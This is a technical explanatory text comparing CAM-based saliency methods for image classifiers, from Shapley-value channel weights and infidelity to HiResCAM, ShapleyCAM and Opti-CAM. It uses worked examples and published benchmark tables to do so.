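The example shows why only one allocation satisfies these axioms. Its payoffs are the sum of two simpler games, one worth 2 whenever channel 1 is present and one worth 2 only when both channels are. In the first, channel 2 is a null player, so channel 1 receives the whole 2. In the second, the channels are interchangeable and receive 1 each. Adding the results gives 3 for channel 1 and 1 for channel 2, the same values as averaging over the two orders of joining. Any game, with any number of players, can be broken up this way.

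Jung and Oh state the requirements slightly differently, using three properties from SHAP, a widely used method that applies Shapley values to machine-learning models. Local accuracy is the efficiency axiom, which here means completeness over channels. Missingness means that an absent feature gets no credit. Consistency means that if a change to the model makes a feature contribute at least as much to every group as before, the feature's value cannot fall. These properties also single out the Shapley value.

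None of the axioms defines what it means for a channel to be absent. Sarpong and Commey think this definition is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley method. Jung and Oh justify setting an absent channel's map to zero by pointing out that a map of zeros adds nothing to the heatmap, but that reveals little about how the head treats a missing feature.

If an absent channel instead had a mean of 0.5, perhaps because that is its average over many pictures, the four payoffs in the table would be 0.5, 3, 1.5 and 4, and the Shapley values would be 2.5 and 1. The ratio between the coefficients would fall from 3:1 to 2.5:1, although both sets of values satisfy every axiom.

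### SHAP-CAM: sample the orders

With two channels, there are four groups to evaluate. The 512 channels of VGG-16's last convolutional layer make 2⁵¹² groups, a number with 155 digits, so nobody can compute the exact values by evaluating every group.

Jung and Oh estimate the channels' Shapley values by sampling. They add the channels one at a time in a random order, record how much each one changes the logit, and average these changes over many orders. Even one order requires running the head about 512 times. They call the method SHAP-CAM, which is different from the method in the 2022 paper *Shap-CAM*.

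They tested SHAP-CAM with VGG-16 networks on images from ImageNet, Pascal VOC and COCO. The table gives the average drop in confidence on 1,000 images from each collection, with Grad-CAM for comparison. A smaller drop is better. Each SHAP-CAM figure is the mean of ten runs.

| Method | ImageNet | Pascal VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 31.89% | 30.73% | 30.74% |
| SHAP-CAM, 1 order | 28.16% | 22.93% | 23.98% |
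| SHAP-CAM, 10 orders | 27.54% | 17.53% | 19.07% |
| SHAP-CAM, 100 orders | 27.48% | 16.71% | 18.27% |

Jung and Oh take this as evidence for Shapley values, since the scores improve as the estimates get closer to the exact values. The improvement is substantial on Pascal VOC and COCO. On ImageNet, a hundred times as much computation lowers the average drop by only 0.7 points, and a single random order already gives most of the advantage over Grad-CAM.

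### LIFT-CAM: one backward pass

SHAP-CAM is far too slow for everyday use, so Jung and Oh also propose a fast approximation, LIFT-CAM. It uses DeepLIFT, which compares the network's output with its output in a reference state, then works backward through the network to attribute the difference to individual activations. In LIFT-CAM's reference state, every activation in the chosen layer is zero.

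DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, the version that Jung and Oh use, replaces the gradient of each nonlinear step with the ratio between the whole change in its output and the whole change in its input:

multiplier = change in output / change in input

In the invented head, switching on both channels raises the input of the ReLU from −3 to 4 and its output from 0 to 4. The multiplier is therefore 4/7. Channel 1 receives 5 · 4/7, or about 2.86, and channel 2 receives 2 · 4/7, or about 1.14. These contributions add up to the logit of 4 and are close to the Shapley values of 3 and 1.

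The rule also works on the saturated head, where gradients and single removals both gave the channels zero. The input rises by 2 and the output by 1, so the multiplier is 1/2 and each channel receives 1/2, its Shapley value.

LIFT-CAM sums the contributions of all the cells in a channel and uses the total as the channel's coefficient. Like Grad-CAM, it needs one backward pass. The coefficients always add up to the difference between the logit and its value when every channel is set to zero, so completeness holds over channels.

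If the head is linear, LIFT-CAM has no nonlinear step to approximate and returns the exact Shapley values. Jung and Oh point out that this applies to the ResNet family when the maps come from the last convolutional layer, and that VGG heads contain only a few nonlinear steps. On a linear head, Ablation-CAM is slower than LIFT-CAM but also exact up to a common factor, because removing a channel has the same effect whichever other channels are present.

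### Does a coefficient closer to the Shapley value give a better map?

To measure how well each method approximates the Shapley values, Jung and Oh used SHAP-CAM with 10,000 orders in place of the exact values. They compared coefficients by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers have the same proportions and 0 when they are unrelated. The table gives this similarity for VGG-16 on 500 ImageNet images, and scores for the heatmaps on 1,000 images. The last column is the share of a heatmap's brightness inside the box around the object.

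| Method | Similarity to Shapley values | Average drop (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Brightness in box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 0.195 | 29.91% | 0.4345 | 0.1002 | 51.14% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.385 | 30.53% | 0.4350 | 0.0969 | 49.14% |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.406 | 31.36% | 0.4457 | 0.0883 | 47.91% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.489 | 31.89% | 0.4427 | 0.0891 | 47.76% |
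| Ablation-CAM | 0.972 | 29.41% | 0.4685 | 0.0873 | 51.87% |
| LIFT-CAM | 0.980 | 29.15% | 0.4712 | 0.0866 | 52.43% |

LIFT-CAM has the best figure in every column. Its insertion score is about 6% higher than Grad-CAM's and its deletion score about 3% lower, with a similar amount of computation. It also does better than Grad-CAM on a network that answers questions about pictures, with an average drop of 14.14% compared with 16.71%.

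However, Ablation-CAM's insertion score is less than 1% below LIFT-CAM's, and it had a similarity of 0.972 even though Desai and Ramaswamy did not set out to compute Shapley values. A rule of thumb therefore achieved most of the gain over Grad-CAM, and on this network the axioms mainly led to a much faster way of getting it.

The scores also don't follow the similarities very closely. XGrad-CAM is further from the Shapley values than Grad-CAM but scores slightly better in all the other columns. Score-CAM has by far the lowest similarity, yet it beats both on average drop. It trails Grad-CAM on insertion and deletion here, whereas Li and colleagues found it slightly ahead on both with the same type of network. On Pascal VOC, Grad-CAM++ has a similarity of only 0.329, but its average drop is 17.20%, practically the same as LIFT-CAM's 17.15%.

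SHAP-CAM with a single random order should give a very noisy estimate of the Shapley values. Yet on the same ImageNet images, it had a lower average drop than LIFT-CAM (28.16% against 29.15%), and confidence rose on slightly more of them (25.9% against 25.2%). LIFT-CAM was clearly better on Pascal VOC and COCO, but on ImageNet a lower average drop does not seem to indicate more precise coefficients.

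The low similarities of the gradient methods may arise because Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM coefficients measure sensitivity, whereas a Shapley value measures contribution. For example, suppose a linear head has no bias and two channels, with weights 1 and 2 and means 4 and 0.5. CAM's coefficients are 1 and 2, and Grad-CAM reproduces them. The Shapley values are weight times mean, or 4 and 1. The similarity between the two lists is only 0.65, although Grad-CAM gives the agreed answer for this head.

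A Shapley value may not belong in the common formula. Jung and Oh argue that a heatmap is linear in the activation maps, so its coefficients should come from a linear model of the logit. In that model, each coefficient multiplies a switch that is 1 if the channel is present and 0 if it is absent, so the coefficient already includes the channel's strength. The heatmap then multiplies the coefficient by the activation map, which counts that strength a second time.

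The effect can be large. In the example with means of 4 and 0.5, suppose the grid has four cells, channel 1 has an activation of 8 in two of them, and channel 2 has an activation of 2 in a third.

| | Cells of channel 1 | Cell of channel 2 | Mean of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| LIFT-CAM or SHAP-CAM | 32 | 2 | 16.5 |

The logit is 5, which matches the mean of the CAM map. Channel 1's cells are twice as bright as channel 2's cell under CAM and 16 times as bright under LIFT-CAM. LIFT-CAM therefore satisfies completeness over channels but not over locations, which are what people look at. Dividing each Shapley value by the channel's total activation would remove the double counting and recover CAM on a linear head. The sensitivity and conservation axioms of Fu and colleagues already include this division because they apply to the amount each channel adds to the map.

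### Infidelity: treat the explanation as a prediction

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (in)fidelity and sensitivity of explanations*, propose a measure that shows how several of these rules are related. They treat an explanation as a prediction of how the score will change when someone alters the input. If the explanation is a list of numbers Φ, one per feature, and the alteration subtracts amounts *I* from the features, the predicted fall in the score is *I* · Φ, the sum of each amount times its number. Infidelity is the average squared error of this prediction:

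infidelity = average over I of ( I · Φ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )²

Lower values are better. In the invented head, the features are the two channel means, and the three equally likely alterations are removing channel 1, channel 2, or both. These lower the logit by 4, 2 and 4, respectively.

| Explanation | Values | Predicted falls | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 5, 2 | 5, 2, 7 | 3.33 |
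| Fall when the channel goes to zero | 4, 2 | 4, 2, 6 | 1.33 |
| Shapley value | 3, 1 | 3, 1, 4 | 0.67 |
| Lowest possible | 3.33, 1.33 | 3.33, 1.33, 4.67 | 0.44 |

The last row is an ordinary least-squares fit of the falls to the alterations. Yeh and colleagues give the general solution, which amounts to the same regression as long as the alterations vary enough:

Φ* = ( average of I Iᵀ )⁻¹ · average of I · ( f(x) − f(x − I) )

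The best explanation depends on how the features are altered. Yeh and colleagues prove that if each alteration changes a single feature by a tiny amount, the gradient is optimal. If each alteration removes a single feature completely, the optimal coefficient is the resulting fall in the score, which is the coefficient Ablation-CAM uses. If the alterations remove groups of features with certain probabilities, the Shapley value is optimal. Choosing among the three rules therefore requires deciding which alterations' effects the explanation should predict.

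Yeh and colleagues also consider a single fixed alteration, such as removing everything at once. An explanation then has zero infidelity exactly when its amounts add up to the total fall in the score, which is completeness. This requirement is weak. In the example, amounts of 3 and 1 satisfy it, but so do 0 and 4, or 100 and −96. Haddad (2025), in *Soft Local Completeness*, argues that completeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation.

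### Expected Grad-CAM: average the gradients over many altered images

Infidelity can also serve as a basis for correcting Grad-CAM's problem with saturation. *Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) had already addressed this problem by borrowing from integrated gradients, a pixel-scoring method that averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image, such as a black one, to the actual image. For the saturating curve 1 − e^(−5x), the average gradient between 0 and 1 equals the curve's full rise. With 20 steps along the line, Integrated Grad-CAM took 54.8 milliseconds per image on a ResNet-50, compared with 11.3 for Grad-CAM.

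With a fixed baseline, the method underestimates the importance of anything that resembles the baseline. If the baseline is a black image, for example, a black object receives little credit even if the classifier depends on it.

*Not All CAMs Are Complete* (Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues, 2026) places Integrated Grad-CAM in a larger family of methods that alter the image, take gradients, and average them into one coefficient per channel. The methods differ in the probability distribution from which they draw the alterations. Integrated Grad-CAM moves the image towards one fixed baseline, while SmoothGrad-CAM adds random noise to it. Buono and colleagues derive the weights with the lowest infidelity and prove that completeness is necessary and sufficient for this optimum. Variants based on SmoothGrad violate completeness, so they cannot be optimal.

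On the saturating curve, averaging the gradient over small noise around x = 1 underestimates the effect of x. The average stays close to 0.034, which predicts that the score will fall by about 0.034 when x goes to zero, but it falls by 0.993. The average gradient along the whole line from 0 to 1 predicts the fall exactly.

The optimal coefficients in this theorem need not themselves satisfy "completeness". In the infidelity table for the invented head, the best values add up to 4.67, while the logit is 4. *Expected Grad-CAM* (2024), an earlier version of the work, applies the requirement to each alteration separately, so the attributed amounts must add up to the change in the score that the alteration causes. The method then combines these attributions into the final weights.

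Expected Grad-CAM, their method, takes its baselines from real pictures. The 2024 version computes the coefficients as follows:

1. Draw a reference picture at random from a dataset.
2. Blend it with the picture under study in a random proportion.
3. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to the activation maps for the blended image.
4. Multiply this gradient by the activations that the layer produces for the difference between the two pictures.
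5. Repeat with other reference pictures, apply a smoothing factor, and average over the repetitions and over the cells of each map.

A black object now differs from most of the baselines, so it can receive credit. The blended images are also meant to stay closer to the training images than blends with a constant colour would.

The formula only approximates the theory behind it. Exact completeness over a layer's activations would require tracking how those activations change between the reference image and the actual one. The formula instead feeds the difference between the two images into the network, which generally gives a different result because the network is nonlinear. The coefficients also already contain activations, and the method multiplies them by the activation maps again, so the double counting in LIFT-CAM can occur here too.

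Buono and colleagues tested the 2024 version with 19 measures. For VGG-16 on ImageNet, the infidelity scores were:

| Method | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Integrated Grad-CAM | 8.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 8.12 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 7.98 |
| XGrad-CAM | 7.88 |
| Smooth Grad-CAM++ | 7.50 |
| Score-CAM | 7.39 |
| Ablation-CAM | 7.28 |
| HiResCAM | 5.73 |
| Expected Grad-CAM | 4.99 |

Expected Grad-CAM's infidelity was 39% lower than Grad-CAM's, but it has an advantage on this measure because it was designed to minimise infidelity. It was also more stable than Grad-CAM, with a largest change in its map of 0.194 after a small change to the picture, compared with 0.27, though Grad-CAM++ did just as well at 0.192. Stability alone is weak evidence that a map is good because, as Yeh and colleagues point out, a map that never changes would be perfectly stable.

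The other rows do not fit the theorem very well. Integrated Grad-CAM comes from a complete attribution method but has the worst infidelity, while Smooth Grad-CAM++, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, does better than Grad-CAM. The theorem concerns infidelity under a method's own distribution of alterations, so a test with different alterations can produce a different ranking.

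Some of the reported numbers may also be wrong. Integrated Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM have identical values on all seven measures reported alongside infidelity, which is hard to believe for two such different methods. On pixel flipping, where lower is marked as better, Expected Grad-CAM has the highest value (62.39, against 55.36 for Grad-CAM), but the text presents this as a good result.

Buono and colleagues also compare the maps by eye. They fault other methods for highlighting the sky in a picture labelled "lakeside" and the background in one labelled "backpack", because these areas are not part of the labelled thing. This comparison judges plausibility rather than faithfulness, since VGG-16 may well use the sky to recognise a lakeside. They acknowledge that smoothing makes maps easier to read but can lower their scores on current measures of faithfulness.

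Draelos and Carin's HiResCAM comes closest to Expected Grad-CAM on infidelity, although it was not designed to minimise that measure. It uses ordinary gradients, with no baselines and no averaging over altered images, but it gives each cell of each activation map its own weight. This change alone accounts for about three quarters of the difference between Grad-CAM's infidelity of 8.12 and Expected Grad-CAM's 4.99.

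## Weights for each location instead of each channel

All the rules so far, heuristic or derived, multiply each channel's whole activation map by one number. Draelos and Carin object to using a single number because a channel's activations can affect the head's output in one part of the grid but not in another.

Suppose a head has one channel with a 2 by 2 activation map, and every activation is 2. The head multiplies the top row by 1 and the bottom row by 0 and adds the results, so the logit is 4. The gradient at each cell is the head's weight there, so the mean gradient is 0.5.

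| Cell | Activation | Gradient | Grad-CAM (mean gradient times activation) | HiResCAM (cell's own gradient times activation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Top right | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 4 | 4 |

Grad-CAM puts half of its heatmap in a row that the head does not use. Both maps sum to the logit, so a completeness check would not detect this error.

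The activation is the same everywhere, so every coefficient produces a uniform map and a better rule for choosing it would not help here. XGrad-CAM's weighted mean is also 0.5, and multiplying by the channel's Shapley value of 4 gives 8 in every cell.

Averaging can also get the sign wrong. With weights of 1 in the top row and −0.5 in the bottom row, the logit is 2 and each bottom cell lowers it by 1, but Grad-CAM scores all four cells 0.5, as evidence for the class. With weights of 1 and −1, the mean is zero, so a channel active only in the top row would be missing from Grad-CAM's map even though it accounted for the whole logit. XGrad-CAM would avoid this second error because it ignores the gradients in inactive cells.

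### The proof for one fully connected layer

HiResCAM skips the averaging step of Grad-CAM and otherwise needs the same computation. The value of cell (i, j), before the usual ReLU, is

HiResCAM(i, j) = Σₖ gₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j)

Draelos and Carin prove that this map is exact when a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. Such a layer has a separate weight for every cell of every channel:

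logit = b + Σₖ Σ wₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j)

The logit is Σₖ Σᵢ,ⱼ wₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j) plus a bias, where the inner sum runs over the cells. The gradient of the logit with respect to one activation is that activation's weight, gₖ(i, j) = wₖ(i, j), so each HiResCAM cell equals Σₖ wₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j). The cells add up to the logit minus the bias.

The network itself computes these products, so the map contains no estimate. A cell's value is how much its location raised or, if negative, lowered the logit, and setting all the activations at that location to zero would undo exactly that change. Completeness therefore holds over locations, as it does in CAM. Grad-CAM instead replaces all the weights of a channel with their mean, which the network does not use to compute the logit.

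The proof concerns the cells of the last activation maps, which are much coarser than the image. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *CAMERAS*, point out that a ResNet's final maps have 7 by 7 cells for a 224 by 224 pixel image, so upsampling fills in 99.9% of the heatmap's values. The proof also measures every contribution against an activation of zero. A different baseline would change the map, just as it changed the Shapley values of the channels.

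### Networks on which the two methods agree

On a network with global average pooling and one linear layer, the gradient is the same in every cell of a channel, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM both give the same heatmap as CAM. Most modern classifiers pool this way, so Draelos and Carin had to modify a ResNet and a DenseNet to end in one fully connected layer without pooling before they could compare the methods on photographs.

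Grad-CAM and HiResCAM also agree for deeper heads as long as the pooling comes first, because each cell can then affect the logit only through its channel's mean. In *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models*, Bhavikatti and Stamp (2026) turned malicious programs into images and trained MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, to sort them into 17 families. Their head starts with global average pooling, followed by two fully connected layers, which probably explains why the Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps looked strikingly similar. They credit the coarse 7 by 7 grid, but at the layer just before the pooling, the two methods should agree on a grid of any size.

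The two methods can disagree even on an ordinary ResNet if the maps are taken directly from the last convolutional layer. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, notes that this layer is usually not the one just before the pooling, because a normalisation step and a ReLU come in between. The ReLU lets the gradient through only where its input is positive, so the gradients at the convolution vary from cell to cell. The proof does not cover this layer either, because the ReLU is then part of the head.

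### What deeper heads and earlier layers lose

Draelos and Carin claim no guarantee for networks that end in several fully connected layers, such as VGG, or for maps from earlier layers.

Part of the guarantee holds for a head of any depth. If the head's output doesn't depend on a cell at all, the gradient there is zero, so HiResCAM leaves the cell dark. Grad-CAM can highlight such a cell, as the 2 by 2 example shows. With a deeper head, however, HiResCAM can give the other cells values of the wrong size or even the wrong sign.

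Suppose the head again ignores the bottom row, and let *t* be the sum of the activations in the top row, which is 4. A network could build each head in this table from ReLUs.

| Head | Logit | Logit with the top row at zero | HiResCAM total for the top row |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| ReLU(t − 3) | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| min(3, t) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 · ReLU(t − 3) − t | −2 | 0 | 4 |

HiResCAM is correct for the first head, which is linear. For the second head, it overstates the contribution fourfold. The third head is saturated, so the map is blank even though the top row produced the whole logit. In the fourth head, the top row lowered the logit by 2, but the gradient at *t* = 4 is positive, so HiResCAM marks the row as evidence for the class.

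For sensitive applications, Draelos and Carin recommend either CAM on a network with pooling or HiResCAM on a network that ends in one fully connected layer. This brings back the restriction on architecture that Grad-CAM had removed. On networks with pooling, HiResCAM has the same guarantee as CAM, so it adds something only when a single fully connected layer takes the unpooled activation maps as input.

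### The case for averaging

Jalwana and colleagues agree that one number per channel is an oversimplification, but they defend Grad-CAM's averaging because it protects against noise. Gradients are extremely sensitive to small changes in the signal, so if each cell uses its own gradient, a slight change in an activation can change its weight disproportionately, and the map may then be misleading. Averaging over the grid evens out these fluctuations, but it also loses detail.

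This objection applies only to deeper heads and earlier layers, because the gradients in a head with one fully connected layer are fixed weights and do not fluctuate. HiResCAM's proof does not hold for deeper heads or earlier layers, so neither method has a clear theoretical advantage there.

Jalwana and colleagues try to keep the detail and remove the noise by averaging over copies of the image instead of over cells. Their method, CAMERAS, proceeds as follows:

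1. Enlarge the image in seven steps, up to about 1,000 by 1,000 pixels.
2. At each size, check that the network still predicts the same class, and skip the size if it does not.
3. Record the activation maps and the gradients, and resize both to the dimensions of the original image.
4. Average the activation maps over the sizes, and do the same with the gradients.
5. Multiply the two averages cell by cell and add up the channels.

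The larger copies produce larger activation maps, so the method also gains some real resolution, whereas Grad-CAM only interpolates. But it loses the exact accounting of HiResCAM, because the network does not compute the product of two averages over differently sized pictures when it processes the original picture.

### LayerCAM: only the positive gradients

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, also weight every cell separately, but for another purpose. They wanted to locate objects precisely with a network that had learned only from image labels. The last layer is too coarse for that, so they needed usable maps from earlier layers, which have finer grids, to combine with the map from the last. Their rule sets negative gradients to zero:

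LayerCAM(i, j) = Σₖ ReLU( gₖ(i, j) ) · Aₖ(i, j)

LayerCAM sets negative gradients to zero at each cell, the same step that turned Grad-CAM into Grad-CAM⁺. This matters where the channels' gradients differ in sign. Suppose that at one location the first channel has an activation of 2 and a gradient of 1, and the second has an activation of 3 and a gradient of −1. HiResCAM scores the cell 2 − 3 = −1, which the final ReLU sets to zero. LayerCAM scores it 2. If the head is a single fully connected layer, the location lowered the logit by 1, so LayerCAM highlights a location that counted against the class.

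That may be acceptable for finding objects, since a patch of a dog that also resembles a cat is still part of the dog. But it explains the score less well than HiResCAM does. Cai similarly complains that LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ conflate locating an object with explaining a decision.

*Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (2023) finds that LayerCAM produces detailed maps at shallow layers, where most CAM-based methods fail, but that noisy gradients make those maps less faithful.

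People who work with small objects still find weights for each location attractive. *On Thin Ice* (2025), on image recognition in wildlife conservation, chooses HiResCAM and LayerCAM over Grad-CAM because animals in aerial photographs are often small, faint or partly hidden. It applies them to Faster R-CNN, a network that finds and labels objects. Finer maps are a reasonable goal for such images, but the proof for HiResCAM does not apply to these maps because much of the detector comes after the layer they are taken from.

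### ShapleyCAM: locations as players

Cai connects this view with the axiomatic one. Jung and Oh had treated the channels as players in a game, but Cai treats the locations as the players, each with its activations from all the channels. The payoff *U* of a group of locations is the head's score when the activations at all other locations are zero.

Each location's Shapley value is the value of its heatmap cell. The method does not need to multiply it by an activation map, so it avoids the double counting in LIFT-CAM. The efficiency axiom gives completeness over locations instead of channels.

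A grid of 7 by 7 cells has 2⁴⁹ groups of locations, about 563 trillion. Cai avoids evaluating them by replacing the payoff with a Taylor expansion, an approximation that uses only the function's value and derivatives at one point. Here that point is the full set of activations. Write *X* for the list of all activations, *X*_S for the same list with zeros outside the group *S*, *X*ⱼ for the list with only location *j* left in, and *g* for the gradient of the payoff at *X*. To first order,

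U(S) ≈ U(all) + g · (X_S − X)

Including location *j* adds *g* · *X*ⱼ to the right-hand side, regardless of which locations are already included. The location's Shapley value is the average of this contribution over all orders of adding locations, so it is also *g* · *X*ⱼ. This equals the HiResCAM value at location *j*, the sum over channels of gradient times activation.

Averaging the gradients within each channel then turns the result into Grad-CAM. Cai presents the derivation as a theoretical foundation for both methods, but it supports Grad-CAM much less, because the averaging does not follow from the game. Cai justifies the averaging on practical grounds, since gradients can be noisy while activation maps reliably keep the layout of the picture. In the 2 by 2 example, the head is linear, so the first-order formula is exact. The bottom cells are null players with a Shapley value of zero,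 but Grad-CAM gives them 1 each.

According to the derivation, the location's total over all channels should be positive, so the ReLU should come after the sum, as in HiResCAM and Grad-CAM, rather than on the separate gradients, as in LayerCAM.

### The second-order term

The first-order formula treats every location's contribution as independent of the others. To capture some of the interaction, Cai adds the next term of the expansion:

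U(S) ≈ U(all) + g · (X_S − X) + ½ (X_S − X)ᵀ H (X_S − X)

*H* is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which records how the gradient for one activation changes when another activation changes. When location *j* joins the group *S*, the new term grows by

½ XⱼᵀHXⱼ − XᵀHXⱼ + X_SᵀHXⱼ

Only the last part depends on who has already joined. In a random order, every other location comes before *j* half of the time, so *X*_S is on average ½(X − Xⱼ). Putting this in leaves −½ XᵀHXⱼ, and the Shapley value of the approximated payoff is

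value of location j = ( g − ½HX ) · Xⱼ

Suppose a channel has two cells, each with an activation of 1, and the payoff is the product of their activations. The payoff is 1 with both cells and 0 with either alone, so each cell has a Shapley value of ½. Both gradients are 1, so HiResCAM gives each cell 1, twice its Shapley value. The product *HX* is also 1 in each cell, and subtracting half of it gives the correct value, 1 − ½ = ½.

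For the last layer of a ResNet-18, which has 512 channels of 49 cells, the full Hessian *H* would have about 629 million entries. But the formula uses only the product *HX*, which a program can compute directly by taking the gradient of *g* · *X* while holding the second factor fixed. This takes one more backward pass than Grad-CAM.

Cai then defines two main versions. ShapleyCAM-H uses the corrected weights cell by cell, like HiResCAM, while ShapleyCAM averages them over each channel, like Grad-CAM. ShapleyCAM therefore gives the Shapley values of the approximated payoff only where averaging makes no difference, such as at the layer just before global average pooling.

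### How much of the Shapley value remains

Even without averaging, the formula gives the Shapley values of a quadratic function that matches the head at one point. The game also includes groups with most of the picture missing, which can be far from that point. On the saturating curve 1 − e^(−5x) at *x* = 1, a single player should receive the whole rise of 0.993, but the first-order formula gives it only 0.034 and the second-order formula 0.118. The efficiency axiom also holds only for the quadratic, since the values add up to the change in the quadratic and not to the change in the network's score.

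For many networks, the second-order term is also zero if the payoff is the logit. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, start from the fact, also used to derive XGrad-CAM, that a ReLU network's logits are linear close to any given picture. The logits therefore have no curvature there, and the same is true of a ReLU head as a function of its activations. The nonlinearity is at the kinks where linear pieces meet, which an expansion around one point cannot capture. ShapleyCAM-H would therefore return the same totals as HiResCAM for the four heads in the table above, including the three wrong ones.

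Cai's payoff, however, is the logit plus the logarithm of the class probability. The second term has curvature because softmax does. On a head built from ReLUs, the whole correction comes from that term.

Its effect is easiest to see with two classes whose logits have no constant term. Let *M*₁ and *M*₂ be the ordinary HiResCAM maps for the two classes before the ReLU. With Cai's payoff, the map for class 1 becomes

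M₁ + c · ( M₁ − M₂ )

If the network gives class 1 a probability of 80%, *c* is 0.20 without the second-order term and 0.31 with it. At 99%, the values are 0.01 and 0.03. The correction therefore subtracts somewhat more of the rival class's map, which may help separate a cat from a dog in the same picture. But it contains no information about how locations interact to produce the logit, and it shrinks as the network becomes more confident.

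Singla and colleagues found the same pattern in maps that score pixels. They prove that the second-order term hardly changes the map when there are many classes and the network gives one of them a probability close to 1. In tests of a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images, the first-order and second-order maps were nearly the same when the network was confident and clearly different when it was not. They conjecture that the second-order maps are more faithful when the network is uncertain.

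In networks that use smooth functions instead of ReLUs, the logit itself can have curvature if the chosen layer is early enough to leave a curved step in the head. The second-order term could then capture real interaction between locations. These cases include transformers, which combine information from different parts of the picture through self-attention, but Cai suspects that a polynomial approximates self-attention poorly.

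## Coefficients fitted to a measured goal

The methods so far all use a formula for the coefficients that is fixed in advance. Another approach is to choose a measurable goal and use an optimiser to search for coefficients that meet it. The search runs the head unchanged, so it doesn't need the linear approximation used in XGrad-CAM or the quadratic one used in ShapleyCAM.

### Opti-CAM: a new search for every image

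Score-CAM masks the image with one activation map at a time and never checks how the network responds to the finished heatmap. Zhang, Torres and colleagues (2023), in *Opti-CAM*, made that response the goal:

find the u that maximises f( X · H(u) ), where H(u) = normalise( upsample( Σ softmax(u)ₖ · Aₖ ) )

Here *X* is the image, *f* is the logit of the chosen class, and *u* is a list with one number per channel. The softmax turns *u* into positive coefficients that sum to 1. The search uses gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves *u* a small step in a direction that raises the logit:

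1. Apply the softmax to *u* and add up the activation maps with the resulting coefficients.
2. Enlarge the sum to the size of the image, rescale it to run from 0 to 1, and multiply the image by it.
3. Run the masked image through the network and read off the logit.
4. Work backward from the logit to the gradient for each number in *u*, adjust *u*, and start again.

The network and the activation maps of the original image stay fixed during the search. Each round takes one forward and one backward pass, so 100 rounds take 200 passes per image, far more than Grad-CAM needs but fewer than Score-CAM.

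The goal rewards keeping the evidence in view, which is different from dividing the credit for it. Take an invented picture in which channel 1 is active only in area A and channel 2 only in area B, equally strongly, with nothing elsewhere. Suppose that area A adds 5 times its brightness in the mask to the logit, and consider three possible effects of area B:

| Effect of area B on the logit | Best coefficients | Brightness of A | Brightness of B |
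|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 2 times its brightness | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| None | anything from 0.5 and 0.5 to 1 and 0 | 1 | anything from 1 to 0 |
| Subtracts 2 times its brightness | close to 1 and 0 | 1 | close to 0 |

When B adds to the logit, it ends up as bright as A, even though A contributes two and a half times as much, because dimming B would only lower the score. When B has no effect, a search that starts from equal coefficients stops immediately and leaves B at full brightness. This may explain a result in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024), which tested Opti-CAM and Grad-CAM on a network that cannot use the bottom of the picture. Opti-CAM highlighted that area more than Grad-CAM did.

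Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on ImageNet. They added a score called average gain, which measures how much the confidence rises under the mask, because a nearly all-bright map can game average drop. These are their results for ResNet-50, in percent:

| Method | Average drop (lower is better) | Average gain (higher is better) | Increase in confidence (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
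|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 12.2 | 17.6 | 44.4 | 66.3 | 14.7 |
| Score-CAM | 8.6 | 26.6 | 56.7 | 65.7 | 16.3 |
| Extremal perturbations | 38.1 | 9.5 | 22.5 | 70.7 | 15.0 |
| Opti-CAM | 1.5 | 68.8 | 92.8 | 62.0 | 19.7 |

Opti-CAM has by far the best results on the first three scores, which measure almost exactly what the search maximised. It comes last on insertion and deletion, although on VGG-16 it was slightly better than Grad-CAM on deletion and worse on insertion. In their slides, Zhang and colleagues gave the method three smiling faces for the first group of scores, a sad face for insertion and deletion, and a neutral face for localisation.

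The Opti-CAM paper attributes the poor results to insertion and deletion, which it says give better scores to small, compact maps than to Opti-CAM's more spread-out ones. That is plausible, since nothing in the goal penalises a large map. But the example with two areas suggests a weakness in the method itself. Insertion and deletion depend on the ranking of the pixels, and the search is not rewarded for ranking strong evidence above weak evidence.

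An explanation should account for the score the network gave the whole picture, but Opti-CAM maximizes the score of the masked picture, even above the original score. On 92.8% of the images, the network was more confident with the masked picture than with the whole one.

Zhang and colleagues also used the masking scores to question localisation. With VGG-16, showing only the contents of the box around the object lowered the confidence by 67.2% on average, but showing only the background lowered it by 44.0%. They conclude that a network's decision depends on context as well as the object. The comparison slightly favours the background, because the black rectangle left in it still shows the object's size and position.

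### Masks without activation maps

An older version of the idea does without activation maps, and therefore without coefficients. The optimiser chooses the mask *m* itself:

find the m that maximises f( X · m ) + λR(m)

The term *R* rewards masks with a desired property, such as small size or smoothness, and λ sets how much that property counts. Extremal perturbations, which Ruth Fong, Mandela Patrick and Andrea Vedaldi published in 2019, optimizes a smooth mask of a given area to keep the class score as high as possible. The limit on area probably explains why it has the best insertion score and the worst average drop in the table.

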